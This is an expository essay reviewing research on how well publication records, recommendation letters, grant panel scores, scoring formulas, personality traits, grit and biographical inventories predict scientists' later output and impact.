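A department hires a scientist for the papers she hasn't written yet. Even growth in her h-index may not reflect those papers. *How relevant is the predictive power of the h-index?* (2013) found that this growth often depends for years on citations to old publications. A better test of a forecast counts only citations to papers published after the forecast was made.

*Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact* (Mazloumian, 2012) analysed citations to existing papers and to future papers separately for about 150,000 scientists. Citation records explained about 80 per cent of the variance in the next year's citations to existing papers, but citations to future papers were "hardly predictable", even with ten indicators combined. The best single indicator was the number of citations a scientist was currently receiving each year, and the other nine added little.

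Penner and colleagues were slightly more optimistic. They divided eminent physicists' careers into years 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 15. For each period, they counted only the papers published in that period and the citations those papers received within it. The correlations between periods were low but statistically significant, and a little higher between the second and third periods than between the first and second. The correlations were much smaller among younger researchers, including assistant professors.

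A later study, *Predicting Citation Counts with a Neural Network* (2018), reached a different result. Mistele, Price and Hossenfelder collected records for 39,412 physicists who had posted their first paper on a public preprint server between 1996 and 2003. They trained a neural network on 28,000 of the physicists, using papers posted before 2008, and tested it on the rest. Its forecasts correlated 0.73 with the square root of the citations that papers written after 2007 received over the next ten years, compared with 0.55 for the h-index alone.

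These correlations are surprisingly high, perhaps partly because some people left physics. Someone who stopped publishing in 2005 will have almost no citations to later papers, and a network given the dates of past papers can often detect that they stopped. Removing the dates made the forecasts less accurate than removing any other input, including citations. Mazloumian made forecasts only up to each scientist's last paper, so predicting who would quit could not improve them. The lower figures are more relevant to a hiring committee, because its applicants all want to stay in research.

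The neural network's accuracy also depended on which outcome it predicted. With the same inputs and physicists, its R² was 0.86 for the h-index ten years ahead, but only about 0.53 for citations to new papers.

Honekopp and Khan (2012) got a still higher figure in a small study, *Future publication success in science is better predicted by traditional measures*. They used the records of 85 oncology researchers up to 2000 to predict the researchers' later publication success. The best combination of measures, papers per year and the citation rate of the average paper, explained about 60 per cent of the variance. The growth rate of the h-index explained 37 to 52 per cent.

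A researcher's past rate of achievement predicted later achievement better than the total did. Someone with 24 papers after 12 years has published more than someone with 16 after four years, but the second person has published twice as fast. The total depends on both speed and seniority, and only speed helps much in predicting the next few years.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between this result and Mazloumian's. With 85 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of variance runs from about 45 to 72 per cent. But picking the best of several combinations in a small sample tends to exaggerate how accurate that combination is. Established oncologists may also be more predictable than beginners, since they have more papers to judge by and may keep the same laboratory and funding for years. The result is good evidence for using rates instead of totals, but it doesn't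 show that a committee could predict a new doctor's career equally well.

*Prediction of junior faculty success in biomedical research* is a small study of new biomedical faculty at the University of Nevada, Reno. Those who later succeeded had started with an average h-index of 12.0, compared with 10.7 for those who did not. The difference was well within the range of chance, although a study this small could easily miss a modest effect.

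Prizes offer a check that doesn't use later citations. Koltun and Hafner ranked highly cited scientists by h-index and by the awards they held five years later. Agreement between the two rankings fell from a tau of 0.32 for 2004 to 0.24 for 2014. Dividing each paper's citations among its authors raised the 2014 figure to 0.33, so a committee should probably adjust for the number of co-authors.

### Persistence over a whole career

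Output is much steadier than citations to new work. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) followed 324,643 scientists from 38 countries who had been publishing for at least 25 years. It ranked them by output against others in the same discipline and career stage, and divided them into a top fifth, a middle three-fifths and a bottom fifth. The early stage covered years 5 to 14 of publishing, and the middle stage covered years 15 to 24.

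| Early-career class | Top in mid-career | Middle in mid-career | Bottom in mid-career |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top fifth | 60.2% | 38.7% | 1.1% |
| Middle three-fifths | 12.7% | 73.0% | 14.3% |
| Bottom fifth | 1.6% | 42.4% | 55.9% |

If early output were uninformative, 20 per cent of each early-career group would reach the top fifth by mid-career. If output followed a bell curve at both stages, keeping 60 per cent of the top fifth in place would require a correlation of about 0.75 between early and mid-career output. The result hardly changed when Kwiek and Szymula ignored the prestige of journals or divided the credit for each paper among its authors. Still, about 40 per cent of the top mid-career scientists had not been in the top fifth earlier. Nearly all of them came from the middle group, and only 1,057 scientists rose from the bottom fifth to the top.

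A revised version of the study added some social scientists, for a total of 320,564 scientists. In *Late blooming in STEM careers 'almost never happens'*, Kwiek told Times Higher Education that only slightly more than half of top performers stay at the top in the next career stage. He thought late blooming might be common in the humanities, which the study didn't cover.

These figures are less useful for hiring than they look. The "early" record covers ten years of work, and a committee hiring a new assistant professor would not have seen most of it. The study also includes only scientists whose careers lasted 25 years, while about half of scientists stop publishing within a decade. Finally, it measures output, and a scientist can stay in the top fifth for decades without writing an important paper.

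### Talent and circumstances

Skill and cumulative advantage would both keep a productive scientist productive. The difference matters when she moves, because she keeps her skill but loses some of her advantages.

Working in a more prestigious department seems to raise a scientist's output on average. In 2019 Samuel Way and colleagues compared matched pairs among 2,453 early-career computer scientists at American and Canadian universities. The prestige of the department where they worked predicted how much they later published, but the prestige of the department that trained them did not. The prestige of both departments predicted how often other researchers cited them. Matching can't remove every difference between the scientists, though, because prestigious departments may have hired people for qualities that their records didn't show.

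In 2019, Weihua Li and colleagues matched junior researchers with similar early records and found that those who had written a paper with a highly cited scientist in their first few years were more likely to become highly cited themselves. The difference was largest among researchers from less prestigious institutions. The highly cited co-authors may have taught the junior researchers or introduced them to others, but they may also have chosen the most promising ones to work with.

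Deaths provide a cleaner test, since co-authors don't choose when they happen. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that after an eminent life scientist died, the surviving co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. This loss is small compared with the usual differences in output between scientists. It may understate how much an eminent co-author helps a beginner, because many of the survivors were already established.

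Work on physicists' wider networks is harder to interpret. *Academic collaborations and movements towards successful careers in physics* (She, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) tracks the co-authors of 35,708 physicists from the fifth to the fifteenth year of their careers. It measures how many co-authors each physicist had and how many of those had also worked with one another, allowing for the number of papers. The most successful group began with co-authors who mostly hadn't worked together, then added new ones while the network became more tightly connected. This group was the most likely to lead research, published the most papers and had the most citations per paper. Physicists who moved between countries also tended to do better.

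A department can't use this finding as a rule for choosing young physicists. The networks developed while the physicists were publishing and becoming leaders, and success attracts collaborators, so success may have shaped the networks. The method also favours finding a link, because She and colleagues kept splitting the physicists into groups only while the groups differed in at least one measure of success. All the physicists had careers of at least 15 years, so the study can't show whether a loose early network makes someone more likely to stay in physics.

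Grant cutoffs create something close to a natural experiment, because applicants just above and just below the cutoff have almost identical scores, and which of them gets the money is largely luck. A 2018 study by Thijs Bol and colleagues compared such applicants for early-career grants in the Netherlands. In the eight years after the funding decision, narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as those who had narrowly missed, partly because the losers applied less often for later grants.

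Early funding did not necessarily lead to better papers. Yang Wang and colleagues studied junior scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly missed a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health. Those who missed were more likely to disappear from the agency's records, but the ones who stayed published about as many papers over the following decade as the winners. In the first five years, 16.1 per cent of the papers by those who had missed and stayed were among the most cited in their field, compared with 13.3 per cent of the winners' papers. A gap remained even after Wang and colleagues removed a similar share of the weakest winners, to allow for the possibility that weaker scientists had quit the other group and so raised its average.

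Among young scientists who either won a grant or narrowly missed one, winning is therefore a better sign of further grants than of better work.

### Using a record at each career stage

A publication from before the doctorate mostly shows that an applicant had the chance to do research and finished something. One or two papers poorly predict how often later ones will be cited, and a scientist's best paper may come at any point in a career. A committee shouldn't reject applicants for having no publications, especially if they come from a college with few laboratories.

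Departments hire most assistant professors three to seven years after their first paper. At that stage, the publication record is somewhat useful for predicting output and less useful for predicting impact. Committees should compare applicants of similar career age, use recent rates instead of totals, and divide credit among co-authors. They should then read the papers, because a count doesn't show whether the applicant or the supervisor had the idea.

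A publication record of ten or more years is a good predictor of how much a scientist will publish. A funder that wants a steady supply of competent papers can rely on it heavily, but one that hopes for a major discovery will still often choose the wrong people. If it funded only scientists already in the top fifth, it would miss some future top performers.

At any stage, a committee should ask what help the applicant had. If two applicants have equal records but only one worked in a famous laboratory, the other is probably the better choice, since both will have the same resources in the new job. The exception is when the laboratory chose its members carefully, because then having been chosen is evidence of ability.

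## Using judgements by mentors, referees and panels

Committees ask for letters from an applicant's supervisor because the supervisor usually knows things that a publication list doesn't show, such as who had the idea for a paper and who kept going after the first experiments failed. Funders ask panels of scientists to judge proposed research. Researchers can check these judgements much as they check tests, by seeing whether two judges agree about the same person or proposal and whether their ratings correlate with later results.

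### Letters of recommendation

*Bias, Fairness, and Validity in Graduate Admissions* (Woo, LeBreton and colleagues, 2020) cites surveys from 1971 to 2004 in which psychology departments rated letters of recommendation the most important part of a graduate application. Little evidence supports relying on them so heavily. *A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) found that letters generally had weak positive correlations with students' later performance. None of its analyses included more than 16 studies, and most had five or six, according to NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014).

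Adding recommendation letters to test scores and undergraduate grades did almost nothing to improve predictions of graduate grades, but it helped somewhat in predicting who would finish. The James G. Martin Center's *It's Time to Abolish Letters of Recommendation* reports that the improvements in the 2014 review were 1 per cent for grades and 6 per cent for graduation. Finishing a degree depends heavily on motivation, which a supervisor can observe and a reasoning test hardly measures.

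In the 2014 review, letter ratings also correlated only weakly with test scores (0.14 with verbal and 0.08 with quantitative). Adding a letter rating to a test score can therefore improve prediction more than adding a second, similar test, even if the letter and the second test predict equally well on their own.

Letters predict so weakly partly because applicants choose who writes them, and professors often decline if they have nothing good to say. Different writers also describe the same person differently. *Letters of recommendation* (Baxter, Brock and colleagues, 1981) examined 80 letters about 40 graduate applicants. The writers did not agree, and their descriptions did little to distinguish one applicant from the next.

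*Letters of Recommendation* (Colarelli, Hechanova-Alampay and Canali, 2002) examined 532 letters for 169 applicants for faculty jobs. Writers who had a stronger cooperative relationship with an applicant wrote longer and more favourable letters, even after the researchers allowed for the applicant's objective qualifications. Some of this is probably favouritism, but close colleagues may also know about strengths that a CV leaves out.

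A committee can judge a referee's standards better if it has seen that referee's other letters. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) used data on doctoral admissions in economics from 2013 to 2019 and found that evaluations by people who had written several letters were more informative than those by people who had written only one.

### Letters and later publications

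In *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, Joshua Hall and colleagues compared recommendation letters with other predictors of research output. They followed all 280 students who entered the University of North Carolina's biomedical doctoral programme from 2008 to 2010. Each applicant had supplied three letters, mostly from research supervisors, and each letter writer had also rated the applicant on a five-point scale from 1 ("exceptional") to 5 ("below average"). In July 2016 the researchers counted the papers each student had published with their thesis adviser.

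The 50 students with three or more first-author papers had an average letter rating of 1.60, where lower is better. The average was 1.93 for the 41 students who had papers but were never first author, and 1.82 for the 38 who had no papers. Only the difference between 1.60 and 1.93 was statistically significant. The 78 students with the best ratings went on to write an average of 1.92 first-author papers, while the 100 with ratings of 2 or worse wrote about 1.14.

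None of the other predictors (test scores, undergraduate grades, months of research experience, and scores from about five half-hour interviews with faculty) distinguished productive students from unproductive ones. The letters may have worked better than the interviews because most of the letter writers had watched the applicants work, whereas the interviewers had only talked to them. The tick-box may also have helped, because it made writers choose between "exceptional" and "outstanding", which are both high praise in a letter.

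The published averages imply a correlation of roughly 0.2 between letter ratings and first-author papers, which is respectable among students who had already passed a selective admissions process. The study is weaker evidence that letters predict better than tests. In a sample of 280, a correlation below about 0.12 would not be statistically significant, so the tests could have a validity of 0.1, and the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 could easily be chance. Woo and colleagues also object that the study sorted students into groups instead of reporting correlations, and that selection had narrowed the range of test scores.

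A strong letter may also help cause the success it predicts. Hirtle and Kovner (2024), in *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students*, analysed 6,362 letters for 2,227 new economics and finance PhDs who applied to a large American research institution. They noted whether each writer recommended the candidate to a top department. In a May 2025 version of the paper, they report that such a recommendation was associated with 0.53 more papers in leading journals within three years, against an average of 0.79, and a 16-percentage-point higher chance of a first job in a top-20 department, against an average of 5 per cent.

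To separate the effect of a letter from the candidate's talent, they used differences in how strongly professors habitually write. Candidates whose letters were stronger for this reason did better, which suggests that the letters themselves affected their careers. The conclusion would be wrong if generous writers also tend to be better advisers or attract better students. But it is plausible, since a strong letter can get someone an interview. If so, unfair letters harm candidates' careers. Letters for Asian candidates were 30 to 40 per cent less likely to contain a top recommendation.

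### Panels that judge proposals

Panels face a harder task than letter writers because they must judge a project as well as a person. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), committees of scientists score each application, and the agency converts the scores to percentiles. Lower percentiles are better, so an application at the 10th percentile is among the best tenth that a committee reviewed.

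Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, tracked 137,215 NIH project grants awarded from 1980 to 2008. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, led to 19 per cent fewer citations. A panel could produce this result just by giving good scores to famous applicants, so Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's publications, citations, earlier grants, career stage and institution. A score one standard deviation worse still predicted 15 per cent fewer citations, and 22 per cent fewer papers among the most cited 0.1 per cent.

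The panels therefore knew something that the applicants' measured records did not show, perhaps the quality of the proposal or a reputation among colleagues.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed 102,740 of these grants, all with scores at the 20th percentile or better. By 2016, NIH's usual funding cutoffs were seldom looser than the 20th percentile, so the close decisions were among applications like these. Within this group, scores accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variance in citations. If one grant were drawn at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score only 54 per cent of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 per cent produced no citations.

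The two analyses are compatible. Citations per grant vary widely, with a mean of 291 and a standard deviation of 574, so a score can be a very weak predictor for any one grant and still matter over thousands of them. In Fang and colleagues' figures, each percentile point worse in score goes with an average of 9.6 fewer citations. Some of that difference may arise because newer grants tended to have better scores and also appeared when papers were collecting more citations.

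Fang and colleagues suggest that panels could pick out the best fifth of applications and then draw lots. Suppose an agency can fund half of that fifth. At 9.6 citations per percentile point, choosing the best-scored half would gain it about 48 citations per grant over a lottery, or about a sixth of the mean. That is a real loss, though reviewers would save time. A lottery limited to applications near the cutoff would lose much less, because the 9th and 12th percentiles differ by only about 29 citations. It would also leave out of the draw applications scored at the 2nd percentile or better, and scores that good did identify more highly cited work.

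### Why funded grants can't settle the question

All of these figures come from projects that NIH chose to fund. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that such data cannot show how well panels predict. Both work at the NIH centre that runs most of the reviews, so they have an interest in defending panels, but their argument is sound. NIH funded 17.4 per cent of the 39,337 applications they examined from 2007 and 2008. Nearly all the funded applications had scores in the best 30 per cent, so range restriction would hide much of any relationship between scores and later results.

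NIH staff also funded about 15 per cent of the successful applications ahead of others with better scores, presumably because they saw merits that the panels had underrated. Li and Agha found some support for this in the 1 per cent of funded grants with scores worse than 50, where citations rose as scores got worse.

Staff also negotiate changes before they release the money. They may ask an applicant to drop a flawed experiment or correct a weak design. Cuts in budget and duration were largest for projects with poor scores, which suggests that staff changed those projects most. The panel scored the original proposal, but the citations come from the revised project, so a panel that correctly spotted a flaw would look mistaken once the applicant had fixed it.

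Some biases could make panels look better than they are. Fang and colleagues point out that projects funded out of order often have their budgets cut, which could reduce their output and make the panel's poor score seem accurate. It isn't clear whether this effect is larger than the biases that make panels look worse.

Extending the trend to rejected applications doesn't work either. If citations kept falling by 9.6 with each percentile point, the average project would have a negative number of citations before the 50th percentile.

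Lindner and Nakamura say that a proper test would fund projects at random across the whole range of scores, leave them unchanged, and judge the results by more than citations. That would be expensive, because the funder would have to pay for proposals that its panels thought poor. A partial lottery, which New Zealand's Health Research Council has used for its Explorer Grants, would be cheaper. A funder that records panel scores before drawing lots can later check whether the winners with higher scores did better work.

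### Spotting important papers in advance

Dean Keith Simonton argues that even creators cannot foresee which of their ideas will succeed, and this is part of his explanation for the equal-odds rule. *Can scientific impact be judged prospectively?* (Lee, Vicente and colleagues, 2003) tested whether judges can foresee a paper's impact. The journal Human Factors gives an award each year to the best paper in the previous year's volume. If nobody can foresee impact, the winners should receive about as many citations as other papers.

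The judges were good at avoiding weak papers but poor at finding the best one. The sample had 1,682 papers from 1970 to 2000, including 30 winners. Winners averaged 1.32 citations a year, compared with 0.59 for other papers, and 23 of the 30 were in the more cited half of their year's papers. But only one was the most cited paper of its year, and another had no citations after 27 years. Since the journal published about 56 papers a year, random choice would have found the most cited paper about once in 56 years.

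Lee and colleagues conclude that the results generally support Simonton, mainly because the award accounted for only 1.4 per cent of the variance in citation rates. The judges did better than that figure suggests, because an award that goes to one paper in 56 cannot account for much variance. If citation rates followed a bell curve, even perfect judges' choices would account for only about a tenth of it. The winners led other papers by about 0.9 standard deviations, as expected from a predictor with a validity between 0.3 and 0.4, which is about as good as an average work sample in hiring. Some of the lead may have come from the publicity of winning, though Lee and colleagues think this unlikely.

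They also compare the award with the number of papers an author wrote, which accounted for 58.9 per cent of the variance in authors' total citations. But people who write more papers have more papers to be cited. The authors' output accounted for only 1.3 per cent of the variance in the citation rate of a single paper, and the award accounted for another 1.2 per cent, so the two were about equally informative.

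The study doesn't directly test Simonton's claim about creators. The judges saw finished papers, which are probably easier to assess than ideas their authors haven't tried yet.

### Agreement and accuracy

Whether two referees agree about a proposal is not enough to show whether their judgements are useful. In the invented example below, the later quality of each project depends equally on the idea and the method. One referee scores only the idea and another scores only the method. Two other referees both score the writing style, and they always agree.

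| Proposal | Later quality | Referee who scores the idea | Referee who scores the method | Both referees who score the style |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first two referees' scores are uncorrelated, but each correlates 0.71 with later quality, and their average predicts it perfectly. The second pair's scores correlate perfectly with each other but have zero correlation with quality, so a funder who checked only for agreement would keep the second pair and dismiss the first.

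In practice, disagreement between referees is often noise, and then it does limit accuracy. Averaging several referees' scores reduces the noise, but not a bias they share. If ten referees all like polished prose, their scores may agree closely, but the average will still favour polished prose.

To find out which situation it is in, a funder has to compare the scores with later results. The same problem arises when researchers use experts' shared opinions as the right answers in a test, as with judgements of AI safety proposals.

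### Using a formula to combine information

Most committees combine letters, test scores and grades by discussing each applicant and forming an overall impression. They could instead turn each item into a number, multiply it by a weight fixed in advance, and add up the results.

A formula usually predicts better than an overall judgement. Woo and colleagues recommend using one for graduate admissions, citing a 2013 meta-analysis by Nathan Kuncel and colleagues in which formulas predicted job performance with an average validity of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for overall judgements, even though many of the judges knew the jobs well.

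One likely reason is that a scoring formula is more consistent than a committee. A committee may give a publication great weight in the morning and little in the afternoon. Suppose its average weights are ideal and would give a validity of 0.50 if applied consistently, but its ratings of the same files on two days correlate at only 0.60. By the attenuation formula, its validity falls to 0.39. A scoring formula with the same weights would keep the validity at 0.50, because it gives the same file the same score every time.

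In *The Search for Economics Talent*, Grove and Wu compared the two methods in doctoral admissions. They traced all 344 people who applied to a top-five economics programme in 1989, including those it rejected, which largely avoids the usual problem of studying only admitted students. The admissions committee had rated applicants on a scale that ran up to 18. By 2006, 226 had finished a PhD somewhere. Applicants rated one standard deviation higher were 16 percentage points more likely to finish and, among those who finished, 15 points more likely to publish in a refereed journal.

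A statistical model based on facts in the files, such as test scores and the prominence of the letter writers, fitted completion better than the committee's ratings did. Its pseudo-R² (a measure of fit, where higher is better) was 0.108, compared with 0.085 for the ratings. Combining the facts and the ratings gave 0.146.

That comparison overstates how well the model predicts, because Grove and Wu fitted its nine variables to the same applicants they used to test it. If we roughly allow for the fit that nine useless variables would achieve by chance, the model and the committee predict completion about equally well, and the committee predicts publishing better. The committee also had more information, including the transcripts and letters. This is good evidence that experts notice things that a few simple facts leave out, but it doesn't show that they are better at combining what they notice.

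A department can have experts score each part of an application and use a formula to combine the scores. NeoAcademic suggests scoring each letter from 1 to 10 and averaging the result with test scores and grades. Woo and colleagues recommend that the department list the qualities it wants, write a scoring guide for each part of the application, and agree on the weights before anyone opens a file. Otherwise, a professor with a favourite applicant can argue for whichever weights would get that person in.

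The formula will sometimes miss something important. If a letter reports that an applicant fabricated data, the committee should reject that person whatever their total score. But committees tend to make too many exceptions. A department should therefore require written reasons for each one, and later check whether the people it admitted as exceptions did better than the formula predicted.

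## Assessing persistence, motivation and personality

Supervisors often praise an applicant's persistence or enthusiasm in their letters. Psychologists try to measure the same qualities with questionnaires, in which people rate how well statements or adjectives describe them. Most psychologists now group the answers into five broad traits: conscientiousness (being organised and self-controlled), openness to experience (being curious and imaginative), extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (being prone to anxiety and low mood).

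Some studies of personality in science compare scientists with other people. Others compare creative scientists with less creative ones, or follow a group of researchers to see who achieves most. A trait can correlate positively with the outcome in one of these comparisons and negatively in another.

### Scientists, other people and creative scientists

*Predicting interest in and attitudes toward science from personality* (Feist, 2012) summarises a meta-analysis that the psychologist Gregory Feist published in 1998, which drew on 26 studies of nearly 5,000 scientists and science students. Scientists averaged 0.51 standard deviations higher than non-scientists on conscientiousness and 0.28 higher on introversion, but only 0.11 higher on openness. The gap in openness was larger within science, where creative scientists scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than less creative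 ones.

Creative scientists were also 0.39 standard deviations more extraverted than less creative ones, according to *Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits*, a set of notes on the same meta-analysis. So a department that favoured introverts because scientists tend to be introverted would be more likely to choose the less creative ones.

Confidence may explain this better than sociability does. Chambers (1964), in *Relating Personality and Biographical Factors to Scientific Creativity*, sent a questionnaire to about 740 male chemists and psychologists. Half were eminent researchers, and each of the others matched one of them in age, field, education and opportunity for research. The eminent scientists were more dominant and showed more initiative.

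These differences are small for selecting scientists. A gap of 0.39 standard deviations between two groups of equal size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19, and a gap of 0.31 to about 0.15. Studies that compare eminent scientists with ordinary ones also leave out most people in between, which exaggerates the correlation.

Conscientiousness could separate scientists from other people because disorganised students tend not to finish the training. In Feist's 2012 study of 655 undergraduates, conscientiousness correlated only 0.08 with finding science interesting, which fits this explanation. Losing disorganised students would also narrow the range of conscientiousness among scientists and weaken its correlation with success. Orderliness may also contribute little to originality, which sometimes requires abandoning a good plan. Openness could show the reverse pattern if many open people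 prefer art or politics to science, while those who choose science have more unusual ideas.

Scientists may not be more conscientious than other people. *An investigation of the personality traits of scientists versus nonscientists* (Lounsbury, Foster and colleagues, 2012) compared 2,015 scientists with 78,753 people in other occupations and found that the scientists were less conscientious and more open. Paul McCarthy and colleagues inferred personality from the tweets of nearly 130,000 people and got the same result, though tweets are a poor guide to how carefully someone works in a laboratory. The comparison group may explain part of the conflict with the 1998 figures, because people in other skilled jobs also have to be organised.

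### A follow-up over 44 years

A better test measures personality early and compares it with people's later careers. In 1950, psychologists at the University of California, Berkeley, spent three days assessing 80 male graduate students, who were 27 on average. Feist and Frank Barron followed up the men in their seventies and published the results in 2003. The psychologists' early ratings of each man's intellect and potential predicted how creative his career was. Personality scores accounted for up to another 20 per cent of the variance in career creativity. The most useful scales were tolerance (accepting beliefs unlike one's own) and psychological mindedness (being interested in why people think and feel as they do). Together, the two ratings and two scales accounted for a little over a third of the variance.

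This would be an excellent forecast over 44 years, but Feist recalls in *Our Karma Ran Over His Dogma* that he and Barron had complete data on only 53 of the men. Another journal had rejected the paper twice, mainly for that reason. With 53 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for "a third of the variance" is roughly 14 to 55 per cent. The four measures would probably also predict less accurately for new students, because Feist and Barron fitted the weights to these men.

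The psychologists' ratings predicted lifetime achievement better than the ratings from the students' advisers, who had known them for about three years. This may be because the psychologists could compare all 80 students, while each adviser probably knew only a few.

### Motivation and published output

Several studies relate motivation to what scientists publish. Busse and Mansfield studied 568 biologists, chemists and physicists in 1984. The best predictor of how many papers they had published was commitment, meaning a need to concentrate intensively on their work for long periods. This held after adjusting for age.

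In 1980, Helmreich and colleagues measured three parts of achievement motivation in 196 academic psychologists. Those who preferred difficult tasks or enjoyed working hard had more publications and citations. Competitive psychologists published more but were cited less, so whether a department would want competitive applicants depends on whether it judges research by publications or citations.

Success may also cause motivation, since a scientist whose papers keep getting rejected may lose heart. In February 2020, 651 science and engineering faculty at ten American universities answered questions about why they did research. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on enjoying and valuing research had about 12 per cent more publications and 23 per cent more citations over the previous three years. Because the survey measured motivation after this success, the success may have caused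 the motivation.

A survey of economists, cardiologists and physicists in five European countries has the same weakness. It also found that curiosity, by far the most common motive among the 2,587 who replied, predicted neither output nor citations. Very few respondents rated curiosity low, so the ratings could hardly distinguish one respondent from another. Output was higher among those with a stronger desire to produce something of practical use. It also rose with the desire to advance one's career, but only up to a point.

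McCabe and colleagues avoided most of this problem because they measured doctoral students' interests and personality 25 years before judging their careers. The students who became leaders in science and engineering had been more dominant and self-confident than the others. Future male leaders had spent 15.3 hours a week on leisure, compared with 19.2 for other men. Future female leaders had spent 58.4 hours a week on research and study, compared with 51.2 for other women, but research and study hours did not differ significantly between future male leaders and other men.

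Most of the differences were small. The study also compared leaders with others, separately for each sex, on about 130 scales and questions about interests, values, personality and preferences, so six or seven comparisons for each sex would be significant by chance alone. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge this and say they looked for patterns rather than relying on any single result. A more serious limit is that the study counted company executives and senior officials as leaders, as well as professors, and dominance may help someone run an organisation without helping them have better ideas.

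People sometimes claim far larger effects for hard work. The mathematician Richard Hamming recalled Hendrik Bode, a manager at Bell Laboratories, arguing that knowledge grows like compound interest, so a person who works ten per cent more than an equally able colleague will produce more than twice as much. If ten per cent more work makes productivity grow ten per cent faster, this is true only if the colleague's productivity grows about a thousandfold over a career. Persistence is also just one of eight factors in Shockley's model of output.

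### What grit adds to conscientiousness

The best-known measure of persistence is the Grit Scale, a 12-item questionnaire by the psychologist Angela Duckworth, who defines grit as passion and perseverance for long-term goals. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Angela Duckworth finds grit is not always the best predictor of success* (2019) describes a study of more than 10,000 cadets at the US Military Academy. Cognitive ability was the best predictor of their grades, but grit and physical ability mattered more for getting through the gruelling initial training. If doctoral programmes are similar, grit should be better at predicting who finishes than whose thesis is good.

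There is little direct evidence on grit in researchers. *The Predictability of Grit on Counselor Educators' Competencies and Publications* (DePue, Swank and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 110 academics who train counsellors. Those with more grit had published more over their careers, partly because they rated their own research skills more highly. As in the faculty surveys, the publications came before the questionnaire, so having published a lot could have led people to rate themselves as more persistent.

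Critics object that grit is mostly conscientiousness under a new name. The meta-analysis *Much Ado about Grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2016) found that the two overlap heavily. Grit therefore adds little to a forecast that already includes conscientiousness.

Duckworth's supporters reasonably reply that the scale doesn't measure grit as she defines it. Scientific American's *Grit* points out that the items meant to capture passion seem to measure self-discipline instead, and that Duckworth has considered revising them. The items on keeping the same interests over time predict success especially badly, with weak or even negative correlations. Frankfurt School's *Study breaks new ground in debate over grit* (2018) describes a study that found a clear link between grit and performance and concluded that earlier research had undervalued passion. That may be right, but it is a reason to develop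 a better scale rather than to use the one available to departments now.

*In a Representative Sample Grit Has a Negligible Effect* (Zisman and Ganzach, 2020) found that grit had hardly any effect on Americans' educational and economic success compared with intelligence. Grit would probably compare better among doctoral students, who differ much less in intelligence than the general population. Even so, a department that already measures conscientiousness has little reason to add the Grit Scale.

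### Scoring a life history

A biographical inventory is a questionnaire about what people have done rather than what they are like. Its questions might include how old an applicant was when she first ran her own experiment, or how many projects she has finished that nobody required of her. To learn which answers are good, the psychologists who build an inventory usually give it to scientists whose work others have already rated, and compare the answers of the highly rated with those of the rest.

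Suppose 60 per cent of highly rated scientists say they ran an experiment at home before they were fifteen, compared with 35 per cent of the others. An applicant who gives the same answer gets a point. If 50 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of the other were the eldest child, applicants get no points for birth order. The list of answers that get points is called a key, and an applicant's score is the total of their points.

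This method finds patterns even where none exist. If psychologists try 300 useless items on 100 scientists, about 15 will pass the usual test of significance by chance. A score built from those 15 would correlate at about 0.7 with the ratings of the same 100 scientists, but its expected correlation with the ratings of anyone else would be zero. Psychologists therefore can't tell whether a scoring key works until they have tried it on new people.

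Calvin Taylor and Robert Ellison, who had earlier helped measure the contributions of Air Force scientists, reported in 1967 on inventories they had developed with scientists at NASA. Researchers then used the NASA scoring key on pharmaceutical scientists, a demanding test because they worked in a different field for different employers. The scores correlated 0.35 with ratings of the scientists' creativity. If those ratings were about as noisy as supervisors' ratings in other jobs, the correlation corrected for noise would be between 0.43 and 0.49, as good as that of a structured interview in ordinary hiring.

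This is one of the better results for any predictor of creativity in research, but an applicant to a doctoral programme has much less history to report than a working scientist. Some items may also repeat what is on a CV. In a study of members of the US National Academy of Sciences, Feist found that those who had first done formal research at a younger age published more over their lifetimes, though they also had more years to publish.

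A scoring key can also reward privilege. Chambers cites a 1948 study of leading American scientists in which 46 per cent had fathers in the professions, when about 5 per cent of workers were professionals. An inventory that asked about parents' jobs might well predict success, because professional families could pay for a good education, but a department that used it would be choosing applicants by their fathers' jobs. Chambers notes that the study had no comparison group of ordinary scientists, whose fathers may have been professionals about as often.

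### How much measured traits account for

In 2008, Simonton tried to estimate how much of scientific achievement comes from inherited traits. For each trait, he multiplied the share of variance in achievement it accounts for by its heritability, the share of differences in the trait that comes from genetic differences. For example, scores on a creative personality scale correlated 0.31 with experts' ratings of 57 mathematicians' creativity, so the scale accounted for about 10 per cent of the variance in the ratings. Its heritability was 0.54, so the estimated contribution of genes acting through this trait was about 5 per cent.

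Simonton guessed that genetic differences in all traits, including intellectual ones, explain between 10 and 20 per cent of the variance in scientists' performance. If roughly half of the differences in such traits are genetic, the traits would have to explain 20 to 40 per cent of the variance, a correlation of 0.45 to 0.63. That seems high for research achievement, but Simonton's criteria included graduate grades and exam results, which tests predict much better than they predict research. The correlation for the mathematicians is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.53.

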